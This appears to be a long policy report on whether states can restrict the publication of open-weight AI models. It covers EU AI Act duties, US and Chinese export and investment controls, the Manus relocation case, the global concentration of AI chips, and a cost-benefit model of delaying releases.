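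In November 2026 the House committees went further and proposed a national initiative to build American open-weight models. Their chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which spread among small American carriers because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. The chairmen expect Chinese models to be harder to remove.

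The initiative would make a later restriction more difficult, because companies and agencies would come to rely on new American open weights and the government would have funded the kind of release it might then want to stop. It would also complicate any American effort to persuade countries such as France or South Korea to hold back weights, since the United States would be subsidising its own.

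### What EU law does to open weights

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, so France does not decide alone what Mistral may release. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider (usually the developer) must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on its model and, if it is outside the EU, appoint a representative there. The Act waives these three duties for open-source models whose weights and architecture are public, but their providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

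A provider loses the exemption if its model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in the 2025 US rule and China's draft. The provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft, although protecting it against theft achieves little once anyone can download the file.

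Mistral has not stated how the Act classifies Large 4. By the approximation used earlier, the model would cross the threshold if Mistral trained it on more than about 32 trillion tokens:

10<sup>25</sup> ÷ (6 × 5.2 × 10<sup>10</sup>) ≈ 3.2 × 10<sup>13</sup> tokens

It may not qualify for the exemption even below that. A licence that requires some users to buy commercial rights does not count as open source under the Commission's guidelines, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 probably fails for the same reason. Many Chinese models, including all those in the earlier table with an Epoch AI estimate, fall below the compute threshold, so the Commission would have to designate them individually.

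Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web. It can also ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it (European Commission, *Article 93*).

### Can the Commission reach weights hosted elsewhere?

The European Commission has legal authority over many foreign releases, but little practical control over the files. A download counts as placing a model on the EU market, and Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* explains that the supply can be free of charge as long as it is part of a commercial activity. If a company in Shenzhen posted the weights of a dangerous model on an American website, the Commission could therefore ask the company to withdraw the model and fine it for refusing. A company with no European assets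 or customers might ignore both the request and the fine.

If the company clearly excludes the EU instead, it may no longer count as the provider. A firm in Milan that builds the model into a product for Europeans would become the provider, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), and the Commission could act against that firm. The Commission could not act on that basis against a criminal in Lyon who runs a private copy and supplies it to nobody.

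CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, reaches much the same view based on attempts to enforce European rules against DeepSeek. It argues that the duty to appoint a representative achieved little because copies of the weights could spread without one. Cerqueira Da Costa (2026), in *Free, Open, and Untouchable?*, adds that regulators have few ways to check what open-source providers declare about their own compliance.

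The Commission has much more influence over Mistral, especially before a release. But unlike an export control, the Act governs supply within the EU, so the Commission could apparently keep a model off the European market while Mistral offered it in Brazil. Mistral would have to block European downloads, and copies would soon reach Europe anyway.

### Who could publish frontier-level weights now?

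| State | Could its developers publish frontier-level weights now? | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, if a leading developer chose to | Its best closed models |
| France | No | Models somewhat behind the best Chinese open ones |
| South Korea | No | Models that have reached the open-weight top ten |
| United Arab Emirates | Probably not | Large models with no clear independent ranking |
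| Switzerland | No | Mid-sized models for research and many languages |
| India | No | Small and mid-sized models, strongest in Indian languages |

The five countries below the United States can all train models, but at the frontier they could only host or adapt what others had published. National Law Review cites one count in which American and Chinese developers made all 50 top-ranked models, and describes France's Mistral as the only developer outside those two countries that observers consistently place near the frontier. If the United States and China both stopped publishing weights, the next comparable weights would probably come from France, though later than they would have come from China.

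A country that only hosts models can keep a model available after the developer's government stops allowing its distribution, though it cannot make the first release happen sooner.

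## Can developers escape a control by moving?

A developer can escape some controls by moving abroad, but starting a new company there is much easier than moving an existing model, because sending the weights out of the country is itself an export. No developer is known to have moved to publish weights. The best-documented move is by Manus, a Chinese start-up that relocated to Singapore and sold itself to Meta, after which the Chinese government reversed the sale.

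### What has to move

The legal seat is the easiest part of a company to move. Founders can register a holding company in Singapore within days and swap their shares in the old company for shares in the new one. But export controls seldom depend on the seat alone. US rules cover everything located in the United States, whoever owns it. Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain that under China's draft, a company can count as exporting technology even if it never gives up control of it.

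Staff can usually take their skills abroad, but not their employer's unpublished code. American engineers who move to Singapore remain US persons, but the rules on US persons don't stop them from helping with a civilian model. China has more power over its citizens. According to CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime*, State Council rules now expressly allow officials to restrict Chinese nationals' foreign travel in cases that involve technology exports.

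Developers can move weights and code across a border in hours, so only the law can keep them in a country. In the United States, that law has been weak since the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) deleted the entry for closed weights from its export control list.

Chips are harder to move because they need a building with a large power supply, and shipping them out of the United States is also an export. A Chinese developer that moved its headquarters to Singapore and kept no parent company in China could probably once have bought advanced chips there without a US licence. In November 2026 BIS extended the licence requirement to Singapore. Many Chinese companies stay in China and rent chips in South-East Asian data centres, which BIS restricted in the same rule, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

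Developers may move to attract investors. Zhou (2026) notes in *The Meta-Manus deal* that a US Treasury rule in force since January 2025 restricts American investment in certain Chinese AI systems. A Chinese start-up that wants American money therefore has a reason to become a Singaporean company.

Moving doesn't help a developer when the law depends on where its customers are. If Mistral moved from Paris to Geneva, it would still have to comply with the EU's AI Act or give up its European customers, many of whom chose it because it is European.

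### Starting again abroad

Suppose ten engineers leave a laboratory in Beijing and found a company in Singapore. Taking the laboratory's unpublished weights with them would be an export and probably also theft. If they take only what they remember, officials would have no file to intercept. Chinese law can treat the transfer of a technical secret as an export, but it would be hard to prove that an engineer had used a secret rather than general experience.

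The engineers could also download Kimi K3 and adapt it instead of starting from nothing, because published weights are outside both the US controls and China's draft. A company that publishes its weights therefore makes it easier for its own staff to leave.

Training from scratch would cost more. The earlier illustrative figure for a model shaped like K3 was 1.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If each chip achieves 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, the run needs about 5.3 million chip-hours, or 22 days on 10,000 chips. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour, it costs about $16 million. Experiments, data and salaries would add a lot, and the engineers might need months to rebuild their tools. A control on moving the old weights would slow a well-funded team but not stop it.

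Some founders already build abroad from the start. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country* describes people who arrive in Singapore with little more than an idea, giving up Chinese grants and subsidies to do so. Others start companies with co-founders of different nationalities. Founders have become more discreet since the Manus decision but are still moving.

### Manus

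Manus makes an AI agent, a program that uses models to plan and carry out tasks with little human help. Engineers at Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, founded in April 2022, developed an early version, according to Chambers' *Offshore shell, onshore roots*. A similarly named Singapore company followed in about 2023, and the product appeared in March 2025. That spring Manus raised $75 million in a round led by Benchmark, an American venture capital firm.

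In mid-2025 Manus moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. It had shut down its Chinese operations by the time of the sale, although some affiliates remained registered in China. By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and annual recurring revenue of more than $100 million.

Manus seems to have moved mainly for capital and customers. Hindustan Times reports that it wanted to avoid US rules on investment in Chinese AI, and US lawmakers had asked questions about Benchmark's stake. In that sense Manus moved to escape regulation, but it was escaping US investment rules rather than a Chinese restriction on publishing.

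On 29 December 2025 Manus announced it was joining Meta, for a reported $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Ten days later China's commerce ministry said it would assess the deal under laws including those on export control, technology transfer and overseas investment. In March 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, called two founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing. The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China* cites a Financial Times report that officials then told them they could not leave the country. Chambers, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes the instruction as guidance, not a formal ban, and the commerce ministry said it was unaware of the matter.

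The NDRC prohibited the acquisition on 27 April and ordered the parties to undo it. Its decision was one sentence long and did not name Meta, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* reports that the deal had already closed and that Meta had built some of the technology into its own products. Meta said the transaction had complied fully with the law.

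The NDRC gave no reasons, so lawyers have had to infer the legal basis. Chinese law defines foreign investment as a foreigner investing in China "directly or indirectly". Chambers suggests that officials treated Meta's purchase of a Singapore company as an indirect investment in a business that had grown up in China. The officials prohibited the acquisition of the Manus "project", a broader word than "company" that could cover the technology and team as well as the shares. Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, concludes that moving a headquarters is not enough to escape the control if the technology, staff or data remain closely connected to China. Neither can say how close the connection must be. The parties could not appeal the decision.

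Meta and Manus complied, though it is unclear which pressure mattered most. The founders had gone to Beijing, where officials could stop them from leaving, and Tencent, an early investor, has its main business in China. In June, early investors including Tencent planned to buy Manus back for $2 billion, and the company was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). The original shareholders had bought Manus back by 12 August, according to Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026).

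Manus later resumed independent operations, according to Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*. The separation disrupted access to the service, and some users had to back up and restore their data. A company can return shares and delete data, but it is hard to tell how much Meta's engineers had learned in the meantime. If Manus had been a model developer and published its weights from Singapore, the same order would not have removed the copies.

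### China's new exit controls

China tightened its outbound investment rules after the decision, announcing new regulations on 1 June 2026 that took effect a month later. According to China Money Network's *China’s New Outbound Investment Regulations and Their Impact on Singapore* (2026), they introduce supervision of the whole investment process and make companies consider where their staff are and where they developed their technology. One lawyer it quotes expects outbound investment in AI to slow temporarily. Officials have also told Chinese AI companies to ask permission before raising Western money, according to Hindustan Times.

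Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* reports that China's securities regulator is also steering companies that list in Hong Kong away from offshore holding companies. Some prominent AI companies have moved their holding companies from places like the Cayman Islands to the mainland, presumably to get approval to list.

The registration duty of October 2026 adds a technology-based check, which applies when listed technology in China comes under a foreign owner or "actual controller". According to ChinaTalk, this codifies the Manus case, and changing a company's country of registration would no longer take such a deal outside Chinese jurisdiction.

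That reading may be too strong, because the draft only requires a filing and would cover an AI agent like Manus only if it met technical thresholds, such as those for accuracy and success rate. If the company had already transferred its technology to Singapore, a later sale to an American buyer might not involve technology "in China". But the transfer from Beijing to Singapore would itself have required registration, so officials would have learned of it months before any sale. In the Manus case, they announced their review only after Meta had agreed to buy the company.

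The definition of control also has gaps. The law firm Greenberg Traurig points out that the ministries have not defined "actual controller" for this purpose, although Chinese company law uses the term for someone who can direct a company in practice. The ministries also have not addressed structures in which an offshore company controls a Chinese one through contracts instead of shares. A foreign investor does not trigger the duty by buying a minority stake without gaining control.

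### Threats to leave Europe and California

Western developers have threatened to leave more often than they have left. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. He withdrew the threat within days, and OpenAI later opened several European offices.

Meta's licence for the Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, gave people and companies based in the EU no rights to the multimodal versions, which handle images as well as text. However, Meta did not move anything out of Europe, and everyone elsewhere could still download the weights.

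In September 2025 OpenAI denied plans to leave California after press reports that its executives had discussed doing so. The company was in a dispute with the state over its restructuring, which state officials had the power to challenge. OpenAI reached an agreement with the state's attorney general the following month and stayed. California also passed a law that autumn requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but the law did not cause many developers to leave.

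None of these rules prohibited releasing weights, so they are weak evidence of how a developer would respond to a law that made its main business illegal.

### Publishing abroad without moving

A developer may not need to move if someone else can publish its weights. Moving and publishing through someone else differ in what crosses the border and whom the restricting state can still punish.

| Route | What leaves the restricting state | Whom can it punish? |
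|---|---|---|
| A foreign subsidiary publishes its parent's weights | The weights | The parent |
| A foreign subsidiary trains and publishes its own model | Perhaps code and know-how | The parent, if the law covers subsidiaries |
| A foreign partner publishes a jointly developed model | Perhaps code and know-how | The domestic partner, if its contribution needed a licence |
| An individual leaks the weights | The weights | The individual, if anyone can identify them |

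A foreign subsidiary is a poor way to escape a control on publication, because the parent company, its staff, bank accounts and chips remain in the home country. If the United States banned publication, it could order the parent not to supply the weights, and Congress could make the parent responsible for what its subsidiaries release. But such a law might conflict with the law of the country where the subsidiary is based, as happened in the pipeline dispute of 1982.

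Subsidiaries are more useful for getting around restrictions on what a company can receive. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* that both American companies confirmed supplying advanced AI to the Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Such units can lawfully buy hosted access because the headquarters test for chips does not cover it. They never receive the weights, so they cannot publish the models, but their Chinese parents might learn from the models' output.

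Joint research is harder to control. In 2022 an international group of about a thousand researchers published BLOOM, an open-weight model trained on a French public supercomputer. Hugging Face, an American company, coordinated the project. Nobody was evading a control, but a similar group could release a model from France even if the United States banned publishing it. American officials would have to show which American contributions were unlawful exports, and researchers who had shared only published papers and code would have broken no rule.

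An individual can leak weights faster than a company can move. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them without Meta's consent for anyone to download.

### Does regulation make developers leave?

Evidence from other industries is mixed. Economists generally find that differences in pollution laws have a modest effect on whether factories move abroad, compared with wages, energy prices and access to markets. A total ban can have a much larger effect. After China banned bitcoin mining in 2021, many miners shipped their machines abroad, and within months the United States had about a third of the world's mining capacity. But some miners secretly continued in China.

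Bitcoin mining and model training both need specialised chips and cheap power. However, a mine needs few skilled staff and earns the same coins anywhere, while a frontier developer depends on hundreds of researchers, large investors and a continuing supply of American chips. Such a developer probably could not leave as quickly as the comparison with mining suggests.

Capital and staff give American developers strong reasons to stay. The government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's two best models in June 2026, but the company did not leave, and it went public in November in what Hindustan Times calls a record-breaking share sale. A small company whose income depended on open weights would have more reason to leave if the United States banned publishing them, because staying would mean giving up its business.

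Chinese developers are in the opposite position, because American capital attracts them abroad as well. Singapore also has trained staff. A Carnegie China study of 10,280 researchers, cited by Hindustan Times, found that Singapore was the fifth most common place for leading Chinese AI researchers to do postgraduate study, and many stay to work there. If Beijing began to refuse licences for open releases, some developers who already had reasons to leave might do so. But a company that moves to attract American investors may decide to sell access to its model instead of giving the weights away, so emigration would not necessarily lead to more open releases.

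Even a successful move takes time. In the earlier example, a ban in country A delayed publication from 1 March to 1 September 2027, when developers in B released their weights. If A's developers restart in B and publish an equivalent model on 1 July, the ban delays publication by four months. If they need until October, B's own developers publish first, and the move does not change when the public gets the weights.

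## How much does the concentration of computing power limit the number of holdouts?

Computing power is so concentrated that few developers outside the United States and China can train a model near the frontier. But the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls every year, so other countries can reach that level sooner than one would expect from their small shares of computing power.

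The argument for expecting few holdouts is that a holdout needs developers who can produce the weights another state restricts, and few countries have the tens of thousands of advanced chips it takes to train a frontier model. A restricting state therefore has to worry about only a few governments, and the United States might reduce that number by refusing to sell chips.

### Who has the chips?

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 large AI computing systems. In March 2025 the United States hosted about 75% of their combined performance and China about 15%. The American systems had computing power equivalent to 850,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the Chinese systems 110,000 and those in the European Union 50,000.

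The data covered only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, so a single missing system could noticeably change a country's share. But a later estimate by a different method is similar. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates, mainly from customs records, that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself, which leaves about 18% for all other countries.

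Ownership of the chips is even more concentrated than their location. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), five American companies owned over 70% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and Google alone owned about a quarter. Chinese companies owned just over 5%. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses the same database but counts electricity instead of operations, which gives a Chinese share of about 11%. The share is presumably higher by this measure because Chinese chips do less work per watt.

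The 5% excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and chips that smugglers bring into China. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, but the number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Counting potential holdouts requires knowing how much computing power each country's developers can get, because the location and ownership of chips don't show who trains models on them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power from cloud companies. A developer in Seoul could likewise rent American-owned chips in Japan, so a country with few chips may still have a developer with enough computing power. A country may also have many data centres but no developer able to use them.

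### How many chips does a training run need?

A developer needs a certain number of chips, whatever share of the world's total they make up. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training. Suppose that it achieves 40% of that in practice. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in both the January 2025 US rule and China's draft, would then take 100 days on

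10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (4 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 8.64 × 10<sup>6</sup>) ≈ 29,000 chips,

where 8.64 × 10<sup>6</sup> is the number of seconds in 100 days.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. The run would use less than 0.2% of that capacity. A country with 1% of the total could in principle do nearly six such runs at once.

In practice no country would devote all its chips to training. Developers also need chips to serve customers, and they use more computing power on experiments than on final training runs. A developer with exactly 29,000 H100s could not commit all of them to one model for 100 days. India, for example, has divided its shared pool of chips among hundreds of projects. Even so, several middle-sized economies could carry out a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations if they made it a high enough priority.

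### The falling cost of a given capability

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations, such as better network designs and cleaner training data. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think, a 32-billion-parameter model that matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, largely because its developers selected the training data carefully. A few benchmarks may overstate a small model's ability, so the general improvement is probably much smaller.

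Nobody can measure the overall rate precisely, so the table shows two assumed rates, a threefold and a sixfold fall each year, for a capability that now takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The chip counts are for a 100-day run on H100s, as before.

| Years from now | Operations at 3× a year | H100s | Operations at 6× a year | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 29,000 | 1.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 29,000 |
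| 1 | 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 9,600 | 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 4,800 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3,200 | 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 800 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1,100 | 4.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 130 |

At the slower rate, a national laboratory could attempt a project two years from now that only a large company could attempt today. At the faster rate, a well-funded university could attempt it three years from now.

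The table applies only to developers who know the new methods. Closed developers keep some of their best methods secret, so the cost may fall more slowly for everyone else.

### Why do Chinese models lag by months instead of years?

The largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, yet Chinese models have trailed American ones by only seven months on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. It also estimates that training DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and offers a speculative guess that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as many.

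A tenfold gap sounds like a lead of several years, but training runs have been growing so fast that it amounts to less than one. Pilz and colleagues report that the largest runs grow four to five times each year. Suppose that one developer always uses g times as many operations as another, that both increase their runs c times a year, and that better methods make each operation a times as effective every year. The smaller developer then reaches any given capability later by

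lag in years = ln g ÷ ln(a × c).

If g is 10, a is 3 and c is 4, the lag is ln 10 ÷ ln 12 years, or about 11 months. If a is 6 instead, the lag is about 9 months. With a fivefold gap (g = 5), the lag is about 8 months when a is 3 and 6 months when a is 6, close to the observed average.

A large and lasting disadvantage in computing power produces a lag of months as long as everyone's runs keep growing, so the short lag doesn't show that computing power is unimportant. If Chinese developers could no longer make their runs larger, c would be 1 for them, and they would fall further behind each year.

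The formula assumes that the smaller developer learns new methods as soon as the larger one does. In practice it learns them later, but the delay can be short. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI introduced o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories built their own within months, some with several times less computing power. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US government commission on China, argues that Chinese developers stay close to the frontier partly because they publish their work and build on each other's.

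Epoch AI objects that better methods help rich developers too. If both sides adopt the same improvement, a tenfold gap in computing power usually remains tenfold in effect. Some innovations widen the gap because they save more computing power at larger scales. One example is the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. Epoch AI therefore expects developers with a tenth of the computing power to follow the leaders without overtaking them. Following is enough for a holdout, which only has to match the weights that another state restricts.

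Counting training operations also leads regulators to underestimate the capabilities of some Chinese models. Kimi K3, for example, has a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a small part of the network processes each token. Training it takes about a twenty-seventh of the operations that a conventional model of the same size would need on the same data. It can't do everything that a conventional model of that size could, but it can store far more knowledge than a conventional model trained with the same number of operations. ChinaTalk observes that developers short of computing power often choose this design.

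The third reason is post-training, in which a developer trains the model further, after the main run, on selected examples and on problems with answers that a computer can check. Much of a reasoning model's ability in mathematics and programming comes from this stage, and copying that ability from a stronger model can take little computing power. Epoch AI estimates that transferring R1's reasoning to another model takes about 4 billion tokens of data. By the usual approximation, training a model with 32 billion parameters on that much data takes less than 10<sup>21</sup> operations, under a hundred-thousandth of the 2025 threshold. One such model scored 72.6% on a difficult mathematics test, compared with 79.8% for R1.

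These savings are smaller outside subjects like mathematics. Epoch AI thinks that distillation probably reduces a tenfold disadvantage severalfold but does not remove it, and developers still need a lot of computing power to train a model by trial and error.

### The rule on rented chips

Until November 2026, a Chinese developer that could not buy advanced chips could usually rent them abroad. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) gives the example of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in South-East Asia. US officials are investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China.

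The rule that BIS published on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that will give companies headquartered in China or another restricted country access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. The threshold is therefore about 750 H100 or H200 chips, the figure The Vanguard USA reports.

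At the efficiency assumed above, 750 H100s could repeat DeepSeek's training of R1 in about five months, but would need more than two years for a run as large as the biggest Chinese ones. The threshold allows small models and experiments, but not the training of a new Chinese flagship model. A developer might try to rent 700 chips in each of several places, but BIS counts data centres together if they share work as a unified whole, and a single training run across them would probably meet that description.

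Suppliers must also look beyond the customer named in the contract. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule covers customers outside the restricted countries that train, help to train or provide models for a company inside one. If a data centre in Johor rents 2,000 H100s to a Singapore start-up that uses them to train a model for a company in Shenzhen, the arrangement needs a licence. If the data centre refuses to tell its chip supplier who its customers are, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use.

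The restriction continues to apply after delivery. A data centre that bought its chips lawfully for local customers needs a licence before it starts to serve Chinese customers above the threshold, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centres that already do so have until 17 February 2027 to get one. Morrison Foerster adds that operators cannot avoid the requirement by building American chips into foreign servers, because the usual exemption for small amounts of American content doesn't apply. The one notable exception covers systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops.

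In the same rule, BIS added a licence requirement for Brazil, Singapore and three other South-East Asian countries that applies regardless of who the data centre's customers are. Recipients with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. The requirement could slow the growth of local developers in those five countries.

The rule may not survive in its current form. WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the authority to impose all of it, since Congress has not passed the Remote Access Security Act, which BIS had supported. A court might conclude that BIS can attach conditions to the sale of a chip but cannot require a foreign company to get a license for its rental business.

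The rule also barely covers other potential holdouts. A French or Korean developer can still buy or rent as many chips as it can afford. But it is unclear whether publishing weights, which Chinese companies can then download, counts as providing a model to them. If BIS decided that it did, a developer in Paris that rented more than 750 chips might need a licence for the arrangement before it published a model. BIS has not claimed this, and the rule seems to have been written for private deals.

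### H200 sales and Huawei's chips

BIS restricts rentals, but its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets it approve direct sales of H200s to China case by case. Among other conditions listed in the Federal Register, a manufacturer may ship no more than half as many units of a chip to China and Macau as it ships to American customers, and buyers must screen remote users.

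The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which opposes the sales, calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had around two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Since an H200 has about the same TPP as an H100, sales on that scale would more than double China's total and give Chinese developers far more computing power than the limit on rentals takes away. The effect depends on how many licences BIS grants.

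Huawei cannot yet replace Nvidia as a supplier. Epoch AI (2026) expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's newest chip is about half as fast as an H100 at 8-bit arithmetic. The company is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, which holds data next to the processor. If it could use only Chinese-made memory, its output might stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

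But less than 4% of Nvidia's output is still 880,000 H100-equivalents, which on paper could carry out about thirty 100-day runs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations at the same time. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a single Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents, enough for one such run in under 40 days if the chips were as efficient in practice as H100s.

Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, which probably limits the use of its chips for training. Epoch AI's best guess, in *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings*, is that Chinese laboratories often run models on domestic chips but rarely use them for the main training of large ones. The China Telecom model described earlier is one exception. The delivery company Meituan also claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, but Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and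 China’s AI Hardware Claims* treats this as an open question. If Meituan's claim is true, export controls can make large Chinese models more expensive and less frequent but can no longer prevent them.

### For how long, and for which models?

Leading developers no longer publish how much computing power they use, so suppose that the best model today took 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The table shows how long developers with different numbers of H100s would have to wait to match a given capability in a 100-day run. The first figure in each cell is for a sixfold yearly fall in the computing power needed, and the second is for a threefold fall.

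| H100s available | Capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today | Capability that takes 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> today |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 15 to 25 months | 26 to 42 months |
| 10,000 | 7 to 12 months | 18 to 29 months |
| 30,000 | No wait | 11 to 17 months |

These waits assume that the developer never gets more chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the capacity that manufacturers add worldwide doubles every nine months. If a developer's own supply grew at that rate, the 29-month wait in the middle row would fall to 16 months. But many developers lack the staff, data or money to use the chips well, and would need time to learn the new methods. A training run as large as the biggest Chinese ones takes about 5,800 H100s for 100 days. France and South Korea have had access to enough chips for such a run, but their models still trail China's.

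The concentration of computing power limits the number of holdouts most for the newest capabilities. For a model that only the leading American companies can train today, China is the one likely holdout in the first year, and a few other countries might join it in the second or third. Concentration does not limit holdouts for capabilities that Chinese open-weight models already have, such as GLM-5.3's ability to build browser attacks, because anyone can download the weights without training a model.

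The small number of potential holdouts matters more for diplomacy than for delay. By the earliest-date argument, a single country can end a restriction by publishing weights, and China has enough chips to do so within months. The longer waits in the table would matter only if China also stopped publishing.

The number of countries that can build the most advanced models may stay small for some time. Epoch AI thinks the gap between American and Chinese models is unlikely to close much in the next two or three years, and that it could widen if the leading companies use their own models to speed up research. Europe 2031 assumes that in 2031 China will still have only about 15% of the world's AI computing power and Europe about 5%. A state that wanted to restrict only each year's most advanced weights might therefore face the same one or two rivals throughout, but it would face more every year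 if it wanted to keep a particular capability out of public hands.

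## What is a delay worth if comparable weights appear abroad anyway?

A delay is worth most when people use it to finish defences that still protect them after comparable weights appear abroad. If they finish no such defences, the delay is worthwhile only if the harm avoided each month exceeds the benefits lost. With the illustrative numbers below, a four-month delay does slightly more harm than good, but a twelve-month delay is worthwhile.

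### A simple model

Suppose that a ban delays publication by m months, after which a developer abroad publishes weights with the same ability. The value of the delay is

V = (m × h) + D(m) − (m × b) − (T × k),

where

- h is the harm that the delay avoids each month
- D(m) is the lasting value of the defences that people complete in m months
- b is what users lose each month because nobody has published such weights
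- k is what the restricting state loses each month because its developers cannot publish, such as customers and influence
- T is the number of months for which the ban stays in force.

T can be longer than m, because the restricting state's developers go on losing users to foreign rivals until the government lifts the ban.

Nobody has measured these quantities, so the following figures are invented. Let h be $30 million, b $40 million and k $10 million, and suppose the government lifts the ban as soon as the foreign weights appear. Defenders complete nothing in the first three months, because they are still finding flaws, writing fixes and installing them. From the fourth month to the twelfth, they complete defences worth $40 million a month, and then run out of practical things to fix.

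| $ million | Four-month delay | Twelve-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided | 120 | 360 |
| Defences completed | 40 | 360 |
| Benefits lost by users | −160 | −480 |
| Losses to the restricting state | −40 | −120 |
| **Value of the delay** | **−40** | **120** |

Before counting defences, each month of delay loses $20 million. The total becomes positive only after six months, when 40 × (m − 3) exceeds 20 × m. Defenders add nothing more after the twelfth month, and by the eighteenth the monthly losses have cancelled the whole gain. If defenders completed nothing, a delay would lose $80 million over four months and $240 million over twelve.

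The result depends heavily on h. If h were $60 million, every month of delay would be worthwhile even if nobody used the time to prepare. But h counts only the harm that attackers could not do with the models they already have, including closed models whose safeguards they can bypass. That makes h smaller than the total harm from AI-assisted crime, and harder to estimate.

### Many small harms or one catastrophe

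Ordinary cybercrime causes many separate losses, so officials can estimate h from experience and correct it as incidents accumulate. The incidents of October 2026, which some security specialists call "Black October", give a rough idea of the scale. LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site, describes a Reuters survey of 16 technology, insurance and cybersecurity firms, most of which saw attacks rise by 30% to 100% that month. But Rapid7 found no increase in critical incidents even though attacks were up 41%, and Sophos and Huntress saw no increase in cases.

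Open weights caused an unknown share of this trend. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #84* attributes it to AI tools in general, which find more flaws and let less skilled people attack many targets at once.

Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, reconsiders his earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic's Mythos Preview had become an open-weight model in April. He had expected attacks to increase through an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden change. After October he mostly stands by the claim, though he is nervous about it and thinks "fine" may have been the wrong word. If he is right, delaying such weights avoids a steady stream of moderate losses, which is the case the table describes.

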